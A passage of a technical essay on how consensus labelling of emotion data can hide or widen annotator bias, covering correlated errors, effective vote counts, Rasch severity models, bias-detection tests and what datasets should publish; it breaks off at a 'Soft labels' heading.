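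A simple vote isn't enough to remove careless annotators' errors if those annotators supply many of the ratings. For *DAiSEE*, Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues (2016) collected ten-second videos of students watching online material and had ten crowd workers rate each video for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration. Panels of three psychologists agreed on labels for 1,157 of the videos. The researchers then discarded every worker whose weighted kappa with the psychologists was below 0.5, which left a median of four ratings per video, and applied Dawid and Skene's algorithm to the remaining ratings. Discarding those workers moved 10.8% of the confusion labels and 2.5% of the boredom labels closer to the psychologists' labels.

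The final labels matched the psychologists' on 70% of the videos they had labelled. That figure is probably inflated, because the same psychologists' labels had determined which workers stayed. The filter also can't distinguish a careless worker from a careful one who reads faces differently from the psychologists.

Individual habits matter less when many people label the data. Snow and colleagues trained a simple emotion classifier on one expert's ratings and another on crowd ratings, with only one rating per headline. The crowd-trained classifier did better on five of the six emotions when judged against the other experts' ratings. Snow and colleagues suggest that each expert has a strong personal bias, which a classifier can learn, while ratings from several workers mix different biases. Dividing the items among several people can therefore help even when each item gets only one label.

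Discussion can resolve unclear definitions, as long as it leads to a better written rule. Two annotators who work from different definitions of mind reading will keep disagreeing about messages like "They all think people like us are trouble". They won't learn why from a vote or an error table, but they probably will from a short conversation. The developer can then choose one definition, add it to the guidelines and ask both annotators to relabel the affected messages.

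## Which biases consensus leaves in place or enlarges

A clearer rule helps when annotators are following different rules, but not when most of them misread a message in the same way. Suppose a calm writer sends a blunt message, and 60% of the annotators a developer might hire would read it as angry. A single annotator would then be wrong 60% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 annotators would be wrong about 85% of the time. Adding annotators makes the vote a better estimate of what most of the pool would say, even when most of the pool is wrong.

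### Messages that most annotators misread

Datasets mix such messages with easier ones. In the next example, one message in five is blunt and 60% of the pool misreads it, while only 10% misreads each of the others:

| Annotators voting | Wrong on blunt messages | Wrong on other messages | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 68% | 0.9% | 14% |
| 25 | 85% | almost 0% | 17% |

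Here, going from five annotators to 25 makes the labels worse. Five votes already remove nearly all the random error, so the extra votes mostly make the wrong label more likely to win on the blunt messages. If the same annotators made their mistakes independently, a consensus of five would mislabel 5.8% of the messages, and a consensus of 25 almost none.

Something similar happens with real emotions. Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2019), in *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English*, asked English speakers to describe an event that had made them feel a given emotion, and collected 143 descriptions for each of seven emotions. They removed the emotion word and had five other people pick the emotion the author most likely felt. Their counts give these rates of success:

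| Emotion the author described | Average annotator right | At least three of five right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| Sadness | 86% | 92% | 68% |
| Fear | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| Anger | 74% | 78% | 41% |
| Guilt | 73% | 87% | 31% |
| Disgust | 60% | 59% | 37% |
| Shame | 47% | 45% | 16% |

Voting raised accuracy on guilt by 14 points but did not change it for disgust or shame. (Two votes can win when the other three are split, which would raise the middle column by one or two points on average.) Annotators often chose guilt for the shame descriptions and anger for the disgust ones. One author gave "when my daughter was rude to my wife" as an example of shame, though many readers would probably expect anger. The author may have felt both but could give only one answer on the form.

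Annotators can lean the same way because they share background knowledge. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals whether artworks were worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. Prelec and colleagues explain that each professional leans towards a low price because they know expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once per person. Similarly, if annotators all assume that fear is rare in workplace chat, the majority label could miss fear that is present.

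### How many independent votes a panel is worth

The correlation *r* between two annotators' errors measures how far they go wrong on the same items. It is 0 if one annotator's mistakes say nothing about the other's, and 1 if both always err together. If each annotator's errors have variance σ², the average of *n* annotators has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)\,r\big)$$

The average of *m* independent annotators has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent annotators that the panel is worth:

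$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived similar limits for information sources in general and called them "remarkably low".

In the example with blunt messages, *r* is 0.25, so five annotators are worth 2.5 independent ones, 25 are worth 3.6, and no number of annotators is worth more than four independent ones. The formula measures how stable the average is, not whether the majority is right, so 25 annotators are worth more than five here even though they produce worse labels.

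The counts from Troiano and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.45 between annotators' errors, which makes their five annotators equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Some of that correlation exists only because joy is easier to recognize than shame. Among descriptions of the same emotion, the correlation averages about 0.36, and the five are equivalent to about two independent annotators. For 74 of the 1,001 descriptions, none of the five chose the author's emotion. Independent errors at the same overall rate would have produced about one such description.

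Language models also make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority label from 100 human annotators as correct. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine gave the same label on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the models had erred independently. Dawid and Skene's algorithm was slightly less accurate than plain voting (70.7% against 72.0%) because it assumes that errors are independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

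Adding more models to a panel helps little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel of 32 models was worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes on whether an answer was right. The panel's votes matched the way people split between the possible answers about as well as two to four randomly chosen people did.

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would provide as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, and suggests that the problem is specific to language models. But that study defines the correct answer as the human majority's, so an error that most people share counts as correct and can't raise the measured correlation between annotators' errors. Troiano and colleagues' data use the emotion of the text's own author as the reference, and with the correlations found there, ten annotators would equal only 2.0 to 2.3 independent votes. The comparison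 is rough because the tasks differ, but it gives little reason to think that human annotators avoid the problem.

A developer who has only the votes can't calculate *r* either. Two accurate annotators both choose "anger" for angry messages and "no anger" for calm ones, so their labels correlate strongly even if their errors are uncorrelated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates the correlation separately for each true answer, which requires knowing those answers.

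### How a vote can widen a gap between groups

An ambiguous phrase might get the label "anger" from 45% of annotators when the writer uses a standard dialect and from 55% when the writer uses a regional one. A majority vote of five annotators changes those rates to 41% and 59%, and a vote of 25 changes them to about 31% and 69%. Voting alone has then widened the gap from 10 points to nearly 40, and a model trained on these labels can widen it further if it has to choose a single answer.

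One annotator's label changes a majority vote only when the others are evenly split. On a phrase that divides people almost equally, this happens often enough for voting to widen the gap. For example, 24 annotators split 12 to 12 about 16% of the time, so if each of 25 annotators becomes slightly more likely to choose "anger", the probability of an "anger" majority rises by about 25 × 0.16 = 4 times as much. With five annotators, it rises by about 1.9 times as much. On clearer messages, even splits are rare and voting shrinks the gap. If individual annotators label a phrase "anger" 5% of the time for one group and 15% for the other, a majority vote of five reduces those rates to 0.1% and 2.7%.

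The overall effect of consensus depends on how annotators' mistakes are distributed across messages. In the dialect example, individual annotators labeled 22% of standard messages and 34% of regional ones as angry, a gap of 12 points. If every calm regional message were equally likely to be misread, a majority vote of five annotators would shrink the gap to about 5 points. But suppose annotators made the same number of mistakes, all on one third of the calm regional messages, and 60% of annotators misread each of those. The vote would then widen the gap to 18 points.

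Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, prove two general results about such gaps. They define the gap Δ as the difference between two groups in how often items get a label:

$$\Delta(Y) = \big|\,P(Y = 1 \mid \text{group } 1) - P(Y = 1 \mid \text{group } 0)\,\big|$$

One result gives conditions under which the consensus gap approaches the true one. It assumes that annotators err independently once the item's content and group are fixed, and that each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. With *R* annotators,

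$$\big|\,\Delta(\text{consensus}) - \Delta(\text{truth})\,\big| \;\le\; \sum_{g} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-R\,K_g(X)}\big]$$

where the average is over the content *X* of group *g*'s items, and *K* reflects how accurate the annotators are on that content. If *K* stays above zero, the difference shrinks exponentially as the crowd grows.

For majority voting, this holds if enough annotators are competent, that is, right with probability at least ½ + ε on every kind of item in both groups. Even if everyone else is always wrong, the vote converges on the correct label when the share of competent annotators is above 1 / (1 + 2ε). That share is 62.5% if competent annotators are right at least 80% of the time, and 83% if they are right at least 60% of the time. In effect, average accuracy must be above one half on every kind of item. The blunt messages fail this condition because average accuracy on them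 is only 40%.

An ideal weighted vote needs much less. It only requires that annotators don't all drift towards pure guessing, because someone known to be wrong 70% of the time on a kind of message is informative once the vote reverses their labels. But setting the weights requires knowing each annotator's true accuracy on each kind of item, and measuring that requires correct labels.

The other result limits how large the gap can be after a majority vote:

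$$\Delta(\text{majority}) \;\le\; \frac{0.469}{\sqrt{V}} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \Delta_r$$

Here Δ_r is the gap in annotator *r*'s own labels. *V* adds up *l*(1 − *l*) over the annotators, where *l* is how often each one gives the label to a group, and the formula uses whichever group has the smaller *V*. If all the annotators have the same gap in the same direction, the sum grows in proportion to *R* and the square root of *V* in proportion to √*R*, so the limit also grows with √*R*. Applied to the examples above, it gives:

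| Individual rates | Annotators | Gap after the vote | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 5 | 19 points | 21 points |
| 45% and 55% | 25 | 39 points | 47 points |
| 5% and 15% | 5 | 2.5 points | 48 points |
| 5% and 15% | 25 | almost 0 | over 100 points |

Singer and colleagues conclude that majority voting accumulates bias in small crowds, but an upper limit can't establish this. Voting nearly eliminates the gap in the last two rows, even though they have the highest limits.

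They also report a simulation in which voting enlarged the gap when there were fewer than 15 annotators. However, half the items in each group were truly positive, and annotators were equally accurate on positive and negative items. With those settings and an odd number of annotators, majority voting labels half of each group positive on average, regardless of the annotators' accuracy, so the expected gap is zero. The gap in the simulation probably came from chance and from ties, which the researchers' rule counts as positive.

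The limit can also be too low, because it assumes that annotators' labels are independent within each group. Suppose each annotator labels 20% of the calm messages "anger" in both groups. In the first group the mistakes are scattered at random, and in the second every annotator misreads the same messages. Each annotator's error rate is the same in both groups, so the limit is zero. But a vote of five reduces the error rate to 5.8% in the first group and leaves it at 20% in the second, creating a gap of about 14 percentage points.

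Smirnov and colleagues examined how voting affects a real gap in error rates between men's and women's descriptions, using the same 1,001 English descriptions. Men had written 423 of them and women 578, and the annotators did not know the writers' gender. Individual labels were wrong for 27.8% of men's descriptions and 23.6% of women's. Majority voting lowered these rates to 23.4% and 18.2%, but it did not close the gap, which went from 4.2 to 5.2 percentage points.

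The one-point increase could easily be chance, since with this few descriptions the gap after voting could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 10 points. The evidence for a gap in the individual labels is also weaker than its p-value of 0.001 suggests, because that value was calculated as if all 5,005 labels were independent. Allowing for the correlation between annotators raises it to about 0.05, close to the 0.047 after voting. The mix of emotions doesn't explain the gap, because the hardest emotion, shame, made up a slightly smaller share of the men's descriptions than of the women's. Whatever causes the gap, more votes from the same kind of reader are unlikely to remove it.

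### Minority readings and discarded items

Voting can also remove a correct reading that only a minority of annotators share. Suppose 20% of the pool speaks the regional dialect and recognises a phrase as a joke, while everyone else hears anger. A single random annotator gives the right label 20% of the time, a majority of five does so 5.8% of the time, and a majority of 25 less than 0.1% of the time. Consensus labels would therefore lose almost all trace of the dialect speakers' reading, which a dataset with one random annotator's label per message would keep at about its frequency in the pool.

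For 145 descriptions in the data from Troiano and colleagues, only one or two of the five annotators chose the writer's emotion. Shame accounts for 52 of these, more than any other emotion. A dataset that stores only the winning label loses most of these correct readings, and later users can't tell that they existed.

Discarding disputed items changes how common each emotion is in the data. All five annotators chose the author's emotion for 499 of the 1,001 descriptions. Authors had described each emotion equally often, yet joy makes up 27% of those 499 and shame only 5%. A classifier trained on them would learn to treat joy as six times as likely as shame.

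### Why votes alone cannot reveal a shared bias

In a hypothetical example, five annotators label 100 messages in the standard dialect and 100 in the regional dialect. They unanimously choose "anger" for 20 standard messages and 34 regional ones, and "no anger" for the rest. The regional writers may have been angrier, or both groups may have been angry in 20 messages and all five annotators misread the same 14 calm regional ones.

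The 1,000 votes are identical in both cases. Kappa is 1 in both, Dawid and Skene's algorithm returns the same labels, and 50 more annotators from the same pool would add more votes of the same kind. Any calculation that uses only the votes gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong in one of them. Telling the cases apart requires an outside measure, such as self-report labels, or an assumption about how the groups really differ.

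Asking annotators how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues prove this with an idealised model of two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In the model, two thirds of people answer yes to each question, with 67% confidence, and the rest answer no with 83% confidence. Both questions therefore get the same votes and confidences, even though their right answers differ.

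They propose asking people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. People who know that the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, not Philadelphia, expect to be outvoted, so the correct answer, "no", is more popular than the average prediction. Across 490 questions, choosing the answer that was more popular than predicted produced 21% fewer errors than majority voting. This might help with dialect, because speakers of a dialect often know how outsiders hear it. It can't help with the warehouse message, because none of the annotators saw the joke that the worker was answering.

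A difference between groups in the rate of positive labels doesn't prove bias. Singer and colleagues describe an annotator who labels identical content identically in both groups, but still gives a positive label to 65% of one group's items and 35% of the other's, because the groups' content differs. They chose to study this gap partly because a developer can measure it without correct labels. Because that measurement doesn't distinguish real differences from bias, their algorithm for limiting the gap in a consensus will shrink a real difference as readily as one caused by bias.

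### The case against consensus and the case for it

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers from seven computing conferences and concluded that consensus labels tend to record the majority's view as fact. They argue that requiring high agreement rewards developers for removing annotators and labels that differ from the majority. They also criticise statistical methods that treat annotators as faulty instruments measuring one true value, which they call the "noisy sensor" fallacy. If a dialect speaker kept hearing jokes where others heard anger, such a method would rate that person as inaccurate and give their votes less weight.

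In one study the review cites, changing the members of a jury of annotators changed 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. This is good evidence that the choice of annotators matters, though it doesn't show which jury was right. The review also cites a finding that 42% of experiments excluded minorities by dropping small groups before the analysis. Munir and colleagues looked for themes in the papers and did not pool their results, so the review doesn't show how often consensus labels are worse than the alternatives. Their search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality" as well as neutral terms such as "ground truth", which may have brought in more critics of consensus than defenders.

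Munir and colleagues favour agreement reached through discussion in which annotators give reasons. They cite research on conflict zones where disagreement about hate speech reached 71% and local experts needed to discuss the cases.

One argument for consensus is that some decisions need a single answer. Software for a crisis line either alerts a counsellor to a message or doesn't, even if annotators would split three to two. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) accept that developers have to combine conflicting labels and ask how to do so fairly. They suggest borrowing from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, which sets out properties that a fair voting rule should have. Even without a vote, somebody has to decide how many of the five annotators must see distress before the software sends an alert. The dataset can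 still store all five votes, because only the decision needs a single answer.

The other argument is that much disagreement is error, and voting removes it. In a simulation by Prelec and colleagues, individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%. Even strongly correlated votes can be worth combining. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 language models that judged labels on online shopping data. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet it was more reliable than any of its members. But Kohli's panel barely beat its best member on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and did clearly worse than it on another (77.7% against 84.2%).

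Minority readings matter most when the label is meant to record perceived emotion, but for felt emotion the majority may be the better guide. In Troiano and colleagues' data, some but not all of the five annotators chose the writer's emotion for 428 descriptions. At least three chose it for 283 of these, so the majority was right about two-thirds of the time.

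## How to detect bias in a set of labels

Often only some annotators have a bias, and comparing their votes with the others' can expose it. When every annotator misreads a message in the same way, their votes agree, so detecting the error requires specially designed items or an outside measure.

### Agreement and label rates between groups

The simplest tests need each annotator's own labels and some information about who the annotators are. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, propose dividing a group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else:

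$$\text{group association index} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and others}}$$

A value of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with one another. To check whether a different value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the annotators' demographic profiles, leave the labels in place, and count how often a random group has a value at least as extreme.

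They tried this on 350 chatbot conversations that 104 people in the United States had judged for safety. Grouping the annotators by age or gender alone showed nothing significant. The index was significant for white men (1.26) and white women (0.75), but not for white annotators as a whole (0.91), so a developer who grouped annotators only by race would have missed the difference between white men and women. The white men agreed so well mainly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", and their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

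An index near 1 doesn't rule out a bias either. Suppose a share *p* of one group would label a message "anger" and a share *q* of another group would. Two annotators from different groups disagree more often than two from the same group, on average, by

$$\big[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

If the shares are 40% and 50%, the extra disagreement is only one percentage point. The label rates differ by ten points, so a developer should always compare those too.

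Measures of absolute distance between ratings have a similar weakness, because they can't show whether one annotator always gives the higher rating. In *Another Approach to Agreement Measurement and Prediction with Emotion Annotations* (Du and Hoste, 2025), four annotators rated valence from 1 to 5 for 94 short video clips. When they had only the words, kappa was 0.33, but pairs of annotators were at most one point apart about 93% of the time. The second figure shows that most disagreements were mild, but a test for bias should also keep the sign of each difference.

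Label rates are most informative when dialect speakers and other annotators label the same standard and regional messages. Suppose dialect speakers label 20% of the standard messages and 24% of the regional ones as angry, while other annotators label 22% and 34%. A real difference in anger between the two sets of messages can't explain why the gap is 4 points for one group and 12 for the other, since both groups read the same messages. At least one group must be treating the dialects differently, but the rates don't show which.

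The result can also depend on the kind of message. In the tweets Dorn and colleagues studied, speakers of African American Vernacular English and other annotators differed significantly on sadness, anger, fear and disgust. Among the tweets with swearing, they differed on sadness, disgust and love.

### Blank answers

All these comparisons depend on what a blank means. Ohman and Koufakou treat a blank as a missing answer in their framework for evaluating multilabel emotion annotation. For each emotion *k* and sentence *i*, they calculate a vote share *p_ik* using only the annotators who labelled the sentence. If two annotators choose sadness and another leaves a blank, the vote share for sadness is 1. Counting the blank as "no emotion" would make it two thirds.

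They then measure disagreement on each sentence in two ways. One is the average variance of the votes over the *K* emotions:

$$D_{\text{var}}(i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\,(1 - p_{ik})$$

The framework measures annotator disagreement in two ways: variance, and one minus the average Jaccard score between pairs of annotators. These measures aren't interchangeable. For "He was gone and the old man felt nothing", two annotators chose sadness and one chose surprise, giving a variance of 0.06 and a Jaccard disagreement of 0.67. To evaluate a model, the framework also compares the model's probabilities with the vote shares, so a model scores better if it is uncertain where annotators were divided.

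In the Hemingway data, the least active annotator agreed much better with the others once the comparison covered only the sentences she had labeled with an emotion. But the other two annotators also agreed more with each other on those sentences (0.49, up from 0.38), so part of the increase must come from which sentences remained. The filter also removes any sentence she deliberately marked as having no emotion. The fairest comparison is probably between her agreement with the others, just under 0.4, and their agreement with each other, 0.49, on the same sentences.

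Emotions outside the list cause a related problem. For one sentence, an annotator chose anticipation and fear, while another left the main field empty and wrote "pessimism". The two readings are close, but the analysis drops the written answer and counts the second annotator as giving no label.

Blank labels can also hide a bias. Suppose an annotator calls 24 of 100 messages in a standard dialect angry. Of 100 messages in a regional dialect, the annotator leaves 40 blank because they are hard to interpret, and calls 24 of the other 60 angry. Counting the blanks as "no anger" gives 24% for both dialects. Leaving them out gives 24% for the standard dialect and 40% for the regional one, though this is a fair estimate only if the skipped messages resemble the ones the annotator labeled.

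### A model of annotator severity

Researchers in educational testing use the many-facet Rasch model to separate the quality of an exam answer from the strictness of the examiner. The same model can separate how angry a message is from how readily an annotator calls messages angry. For message *n*, annotator *j* and rating category *k*, it is

$$\log\frac{P_{njk}}{P_{nj(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

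The left side is the log-odds of choosing category *k* over the one below it, such as "strong anger" over "some anger". The message's level of anger is θ, the annotator's severity, or reluctance to give a higher rating, is α, and the threshold for the category is τ. If annotators answer several questions about each message, researchers also subtract a difficulty for each question. To test for bias towards authors in group *g*, they add a term:

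$$\log\frac{P_{njk}}{P_{nj(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \tau_k - \beta_{jg}$$

A negative β means that the annotator needs less evidence to call that group's messages angry.

In an invented example, annotators A and B give yes-or-no labels to the same messages. For simplicity, all the messages in a column are equally angry:

| | Standard messages labelled "anger" | Regional messages labelled "anger" |
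|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% |
| B | 10% | 40% |

On standard messages, A's odds of choosing "anger" are 0.25 and B's are 0.11. A's odds are 2.25 times as high, so B's severity is higher by log 2.25, or 0.81. On regional messages, A's odds are 0.67. If B were stricter than A by the same amount on these messages, B's odds would be 0.67 / 2.25, or 0.30, and B would label 23% of them "anger". B actually labels 40% of them "anger", the same share as A, so B's β for regional writers is 0.81 lower than A's. Comparing only the regional messages would have missed this difference.

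This calculation only works because A and B labelled the same messages. If they had labelled different ones, B's low rate on standard messages could mean that B is strict or that B received calmer messages. Adding the same number to B's severity and to the anger level of B's messages leaves every prediction unchanged, so no amount of data would show which explanation is right. The model can still compare A and B when they have no messages in common, as long as each shares some with a third annotator, C.

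The same arithmetic prevents the model from detecting a bias that all annotators share. If every annotator has the same β for regional writers, setting β to zero and raising the anger level of all regional messages to compensate gives the same predictions. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of research on biased test questions, describes an equivalent problem. Researchers need some "anchor" questions that work the same way for both groups being compared, and if they are unsure of the anchors, they can confuse bias with a real difference between the groups.

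### Rasch models on real labels

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, applied item response theory to hate speech, another subjective judgement. About 10,000 annotators had answered ten questions about some 50,000 social media comments, such as how insulting each one was. The researchers mostly didn't know who had written the comments, so they tested whether annotators' severity varied with the group that a comment attacked.

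Researchers fitted a model of annotator severity, the tendency to rate comments as more hateful, separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people. They then compared each annotator's two severity estimates. After allowing for a comment's estimated hatefulness, the median Black annotator had 1.42 times the odds of choosing a more hateful rating when the comment targeted Black people rather than white people. For the median white annotator, the figure was 0.97. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was similar within both groups of annotators, so comparing their internal agreement would not have revealed this difference.

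Severity is measured relative to the other annotators, most of whom were white, so the 0.97 doesn't show that white annotators were neutral. Sachdeva and colleagues say "sensitivity" instead of "bias" because nobody knows the correct ratings.

The estimates for individual annotators are also much weaker than those for groups. The 4,276 annotators in the comparison contributed at most 27,019 ratings of comments, or about six each on average. Most showed no significant lean, and with thousands of tests at a significance threshold of 0.10, many unbiased people could appear biased by chance. A developer should therefore look at more of an annotator's labels before concluding that the person is biased.

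Experts can differ even more in severity. *Assessing the Reliability of the Framework for Equitable and Effective Teaching* describes eight supervisors who rated apprentice teachers. Their severities ranged from −1.57 to 0.80 on a log-odds scale, so for the same teaching, the most lenient supervisor had about 11 times the harshest supervisor's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores. All eight passed the usual model-fit checks, because a rater can be consistently harsh.

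Checks for label bias can cause harm if developers use them to remove annotators. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) describes using fit statistics and other indicators to remove annotators who seemed to give poor labels. This could exclude dialect speakers along with careless workers.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine language models with human annotators on the same hate speech questions. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. Of the 126 terms for a model's severity towards comments about a particular group, 82 were significant. For example, every model called comments targeting Muslims hateful more readily than its overall severity would predict. Human labels had set each comment's level of hatefulness, so these differences don't show whether the models or the people were right.

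The model can also show that a rating scale doesn't work. The language models agreed well on whether comments called for violence (alpha of 0.76), but the estimated thresholds for that question were out of order. This suggests that the language models weren't using its five answers as steps on a single scale. Sachdeva and Boudol recommend merging answer categories when this happens.

### Annotators who change over time

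The basic Rasch model gives each annotator a single severity. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* notes that this assumption is too strict if severity fluctuates, and mentions adding a random term to allow for it. However, if annotators get tired or upset together, their severities may move in the same direction.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for such changes in annotators who choose the better of two chatbot answers. Developers use these choices to train the chatbot. The paper's hypothesis is that people under sustained strain, for instance from reading about abuse all day, start to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. If 20% of labels come from people in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall rate of choosing that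 answer rises by 3 points. Adding more annotators under the same conditions won't remove the shift.

An auditor with annotator IDs and timestamps could check whether preferences drift during a session, or change for many annotators at once after a run of distressing prompts. Finding no drift after controlling for the topic and for changes to the guidelines and the chatbot would count against the hypothesis.

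Nobody has yet tested the proposal on real annotators' data. The planned pilot would use 200 prompts to compare the emotional style of answers from three training stages of one open model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that even a positive result would not show that annotators' states caused the differences. The affective priming study of podcast ratings supports the general idea that an annotator's recent experience matters, but it covered two-minute windows rather than lasting strain.

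A simpler check is to give annotators the same item twice. One of Du and Hoste's annotators relabelled all 94 clips after 114 days and again after 290 days, and matched their own earlier labels more often than different annotators matched one another. One person's labels can't show how much annotators usually drift, but a developer could repeat a few items at the start and end of every session. Because the items stay the same, any consistent change in their labels would have to come from the annotators or their circumstances.

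### Items designed as tests

A developer can test whether annotators react to who wrote a message by showing them the same text with different stated authors. Half the annotators, chosen at random, might read that a man wrote the warehouse message, and the other half that a woman did. Because the text is identical and the assignment random, any difference in labels beyond chance must come from the stated author. The experiment in which therapists read the same patient descriptions with photographs of Black or white people used this design. Unlike a Rasch model, this kind of test can detect a bias that all annotators share.

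To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in "anger" labels from 40% to 50%, the test needs nearly 400 independent labels of each version. Each annotator should see only one version of a text, because someone who sees both may guess the test's purpose and answer more carefully than usual.

A difference in labels can be justified, because the author's background can change what a phrase means. Dorn and colleagues cite research in which white audiences may take "You're a fool" as an insult, while in African American communities it often signals play. An annotator who drops the label "anger" after learning who wrote the message may have understood it better. The test also measures only the effect of what annotators are told about the author, so it can miss annotators who mistake a dialect for rudeness whatever name appears above the text.

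Changing other parts of the task can reveal other problems. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, most of the language models became less likely to rate the same comments as hateful. The change was significant for the four least capable models. For one of them, the odds of giving a higher rating fell by almost half.

A developer can also ask annotators to predict how a member of another group would label a message, as *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) describes. If annotators who don't speak a dialect label a message "anger" but correctly predict that dialect speakers will call it a joke, they know about the other reading. If they predict that dialect speakers will also choose "anger", they may not know the expression, and a dialect speaker could explain it in the guidelines.

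Reference vignettes test whether people use a rating scale in the same way. These are short descriptions that every annotator rates along with the real messages. Suppose annotators C and D both rate the warehouse message's anger at 4 out of 7. They also rate three vignettes:

| Vignette | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sighs at a slow printer | 1 | 4 |
| Someone argues with a colleague | 4 | 5 |
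| Someone shouts and throws a phone | 6 | 7 |

C thinks the worker is about as angry as the person arguing, while D thinks the worker is about as angry as the person sighing, so they disagree even though they gave the same score. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021) makes a similar point about students and forensic examiners. If the two groups use a response scale differently, comparing how difficult they found the same faces is not valid.

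Vignettes only help if annotators all understand them the same way and rate them by the same standard they use for real messages. A vignette in standard English also can't show how someone reads a regional dialect. But because everyone rates them, vignettes can serve as the shared items needed to fit a Rasch model. The hate speech project used a reference set of 70 real comments for this purpose, each with more than 200 annotations.

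### Comparison with an outside measure

A developer who has self-reports can test for bias most directly by comparing labels for people who reported the same level of emotion. Suppose that among writers who rated their own anger at 2 out of 5, annotators label 10% of standard messages and 24% of regional ones "anger". Among writers who chose 4, the rates are 70% and 74%. Annotators then seem to misread mainly the calmer regional writers, which the overall label rates would not have shown. Chen and Joo used the same logic when they compared men and women with the same facial movements.

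Errors in the outside measure can create a false gap, as the smile detector could have done. To allow for this, a developer can check the measure against a better one on a small sample, estimate the original measure's error rates for each group, and calculate the gap those errors would produce even if the annotators were unbiased. The observed gap is evidence of bias only if it is larger than this.

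A noisy measure can also hide a real bias. *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data* (2025) reports simulated tests in which some questions were unfairly hard for one group. A standard method found 43% of the unfair questions when the test's reliability (the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences) was 0.60, and 87% when it was 0.90. Finding no bias with a noisy measure is therefore weak evidence that the labels are fair.

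Self-reports can also make accurate annotators look biased if one group is less willing to admit to an emotion. Suppose both groups are angry in 20 of 100 messages, but regional writers report only 15 of theirs. Perfect annotators would label "anger" in 5 of the 85 regional messages not reported as angry, or 6%, and in none of the standard ones. Collecting more reports of the same kind wouldn't fix this, but anonymous reports might show whether writers had held back.

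### What a dataset needs to publish

The tests need different information, and developers can't easily recover most of it later:

| Test | What the dataset must include |
|---|---|
| Agreement and label rates by group | Every annotator's label for every item, annotator IDs, annotators' relevant backgrounds, and the author's or speaker's group |
| Rasch model of severity | Enough shared items to link the annotators, and a record of how the developer assigned items |
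| Changes over time | The time and order of each label, breaks, repeated items, and dates of changes to the guidelines |
| Altered authors and vignettes | Exactly what each annotator saw, including any stated author |
| Outside measure | Its value for each item, and evidence of how accurate it is for each group |

Blank answers, "no emotion" and "can't tell" need separate codes. Ohman and Koufakou recommend that dataset documentation also describe patterns in the missing labels. Sachdeva and colleagues ask for details of pay, recruitment, training and quality control. The documentation should include the labels of any annotators the developer removed, so that others can check whether the removals excluded the views of a particular group.

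Publishing detailed information about annotators can threaten their privacy, especially when only one person in the pool has a certain combination of age, region and dialect. Developers can replace names with random IDs, use broad categories, and share the most sensitive details only with approved researchers.

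## Training on each annotator's labels instead of one consensus

If a dataset includes every annotator's labels, a developer can train a model on them without forming a consensus. The model then predicts how annotators' labels for a message would be split, or which label each annotator would choose. This keeps the minority readings that a vote discards, but the labels still come from the same people.

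### Soft labels

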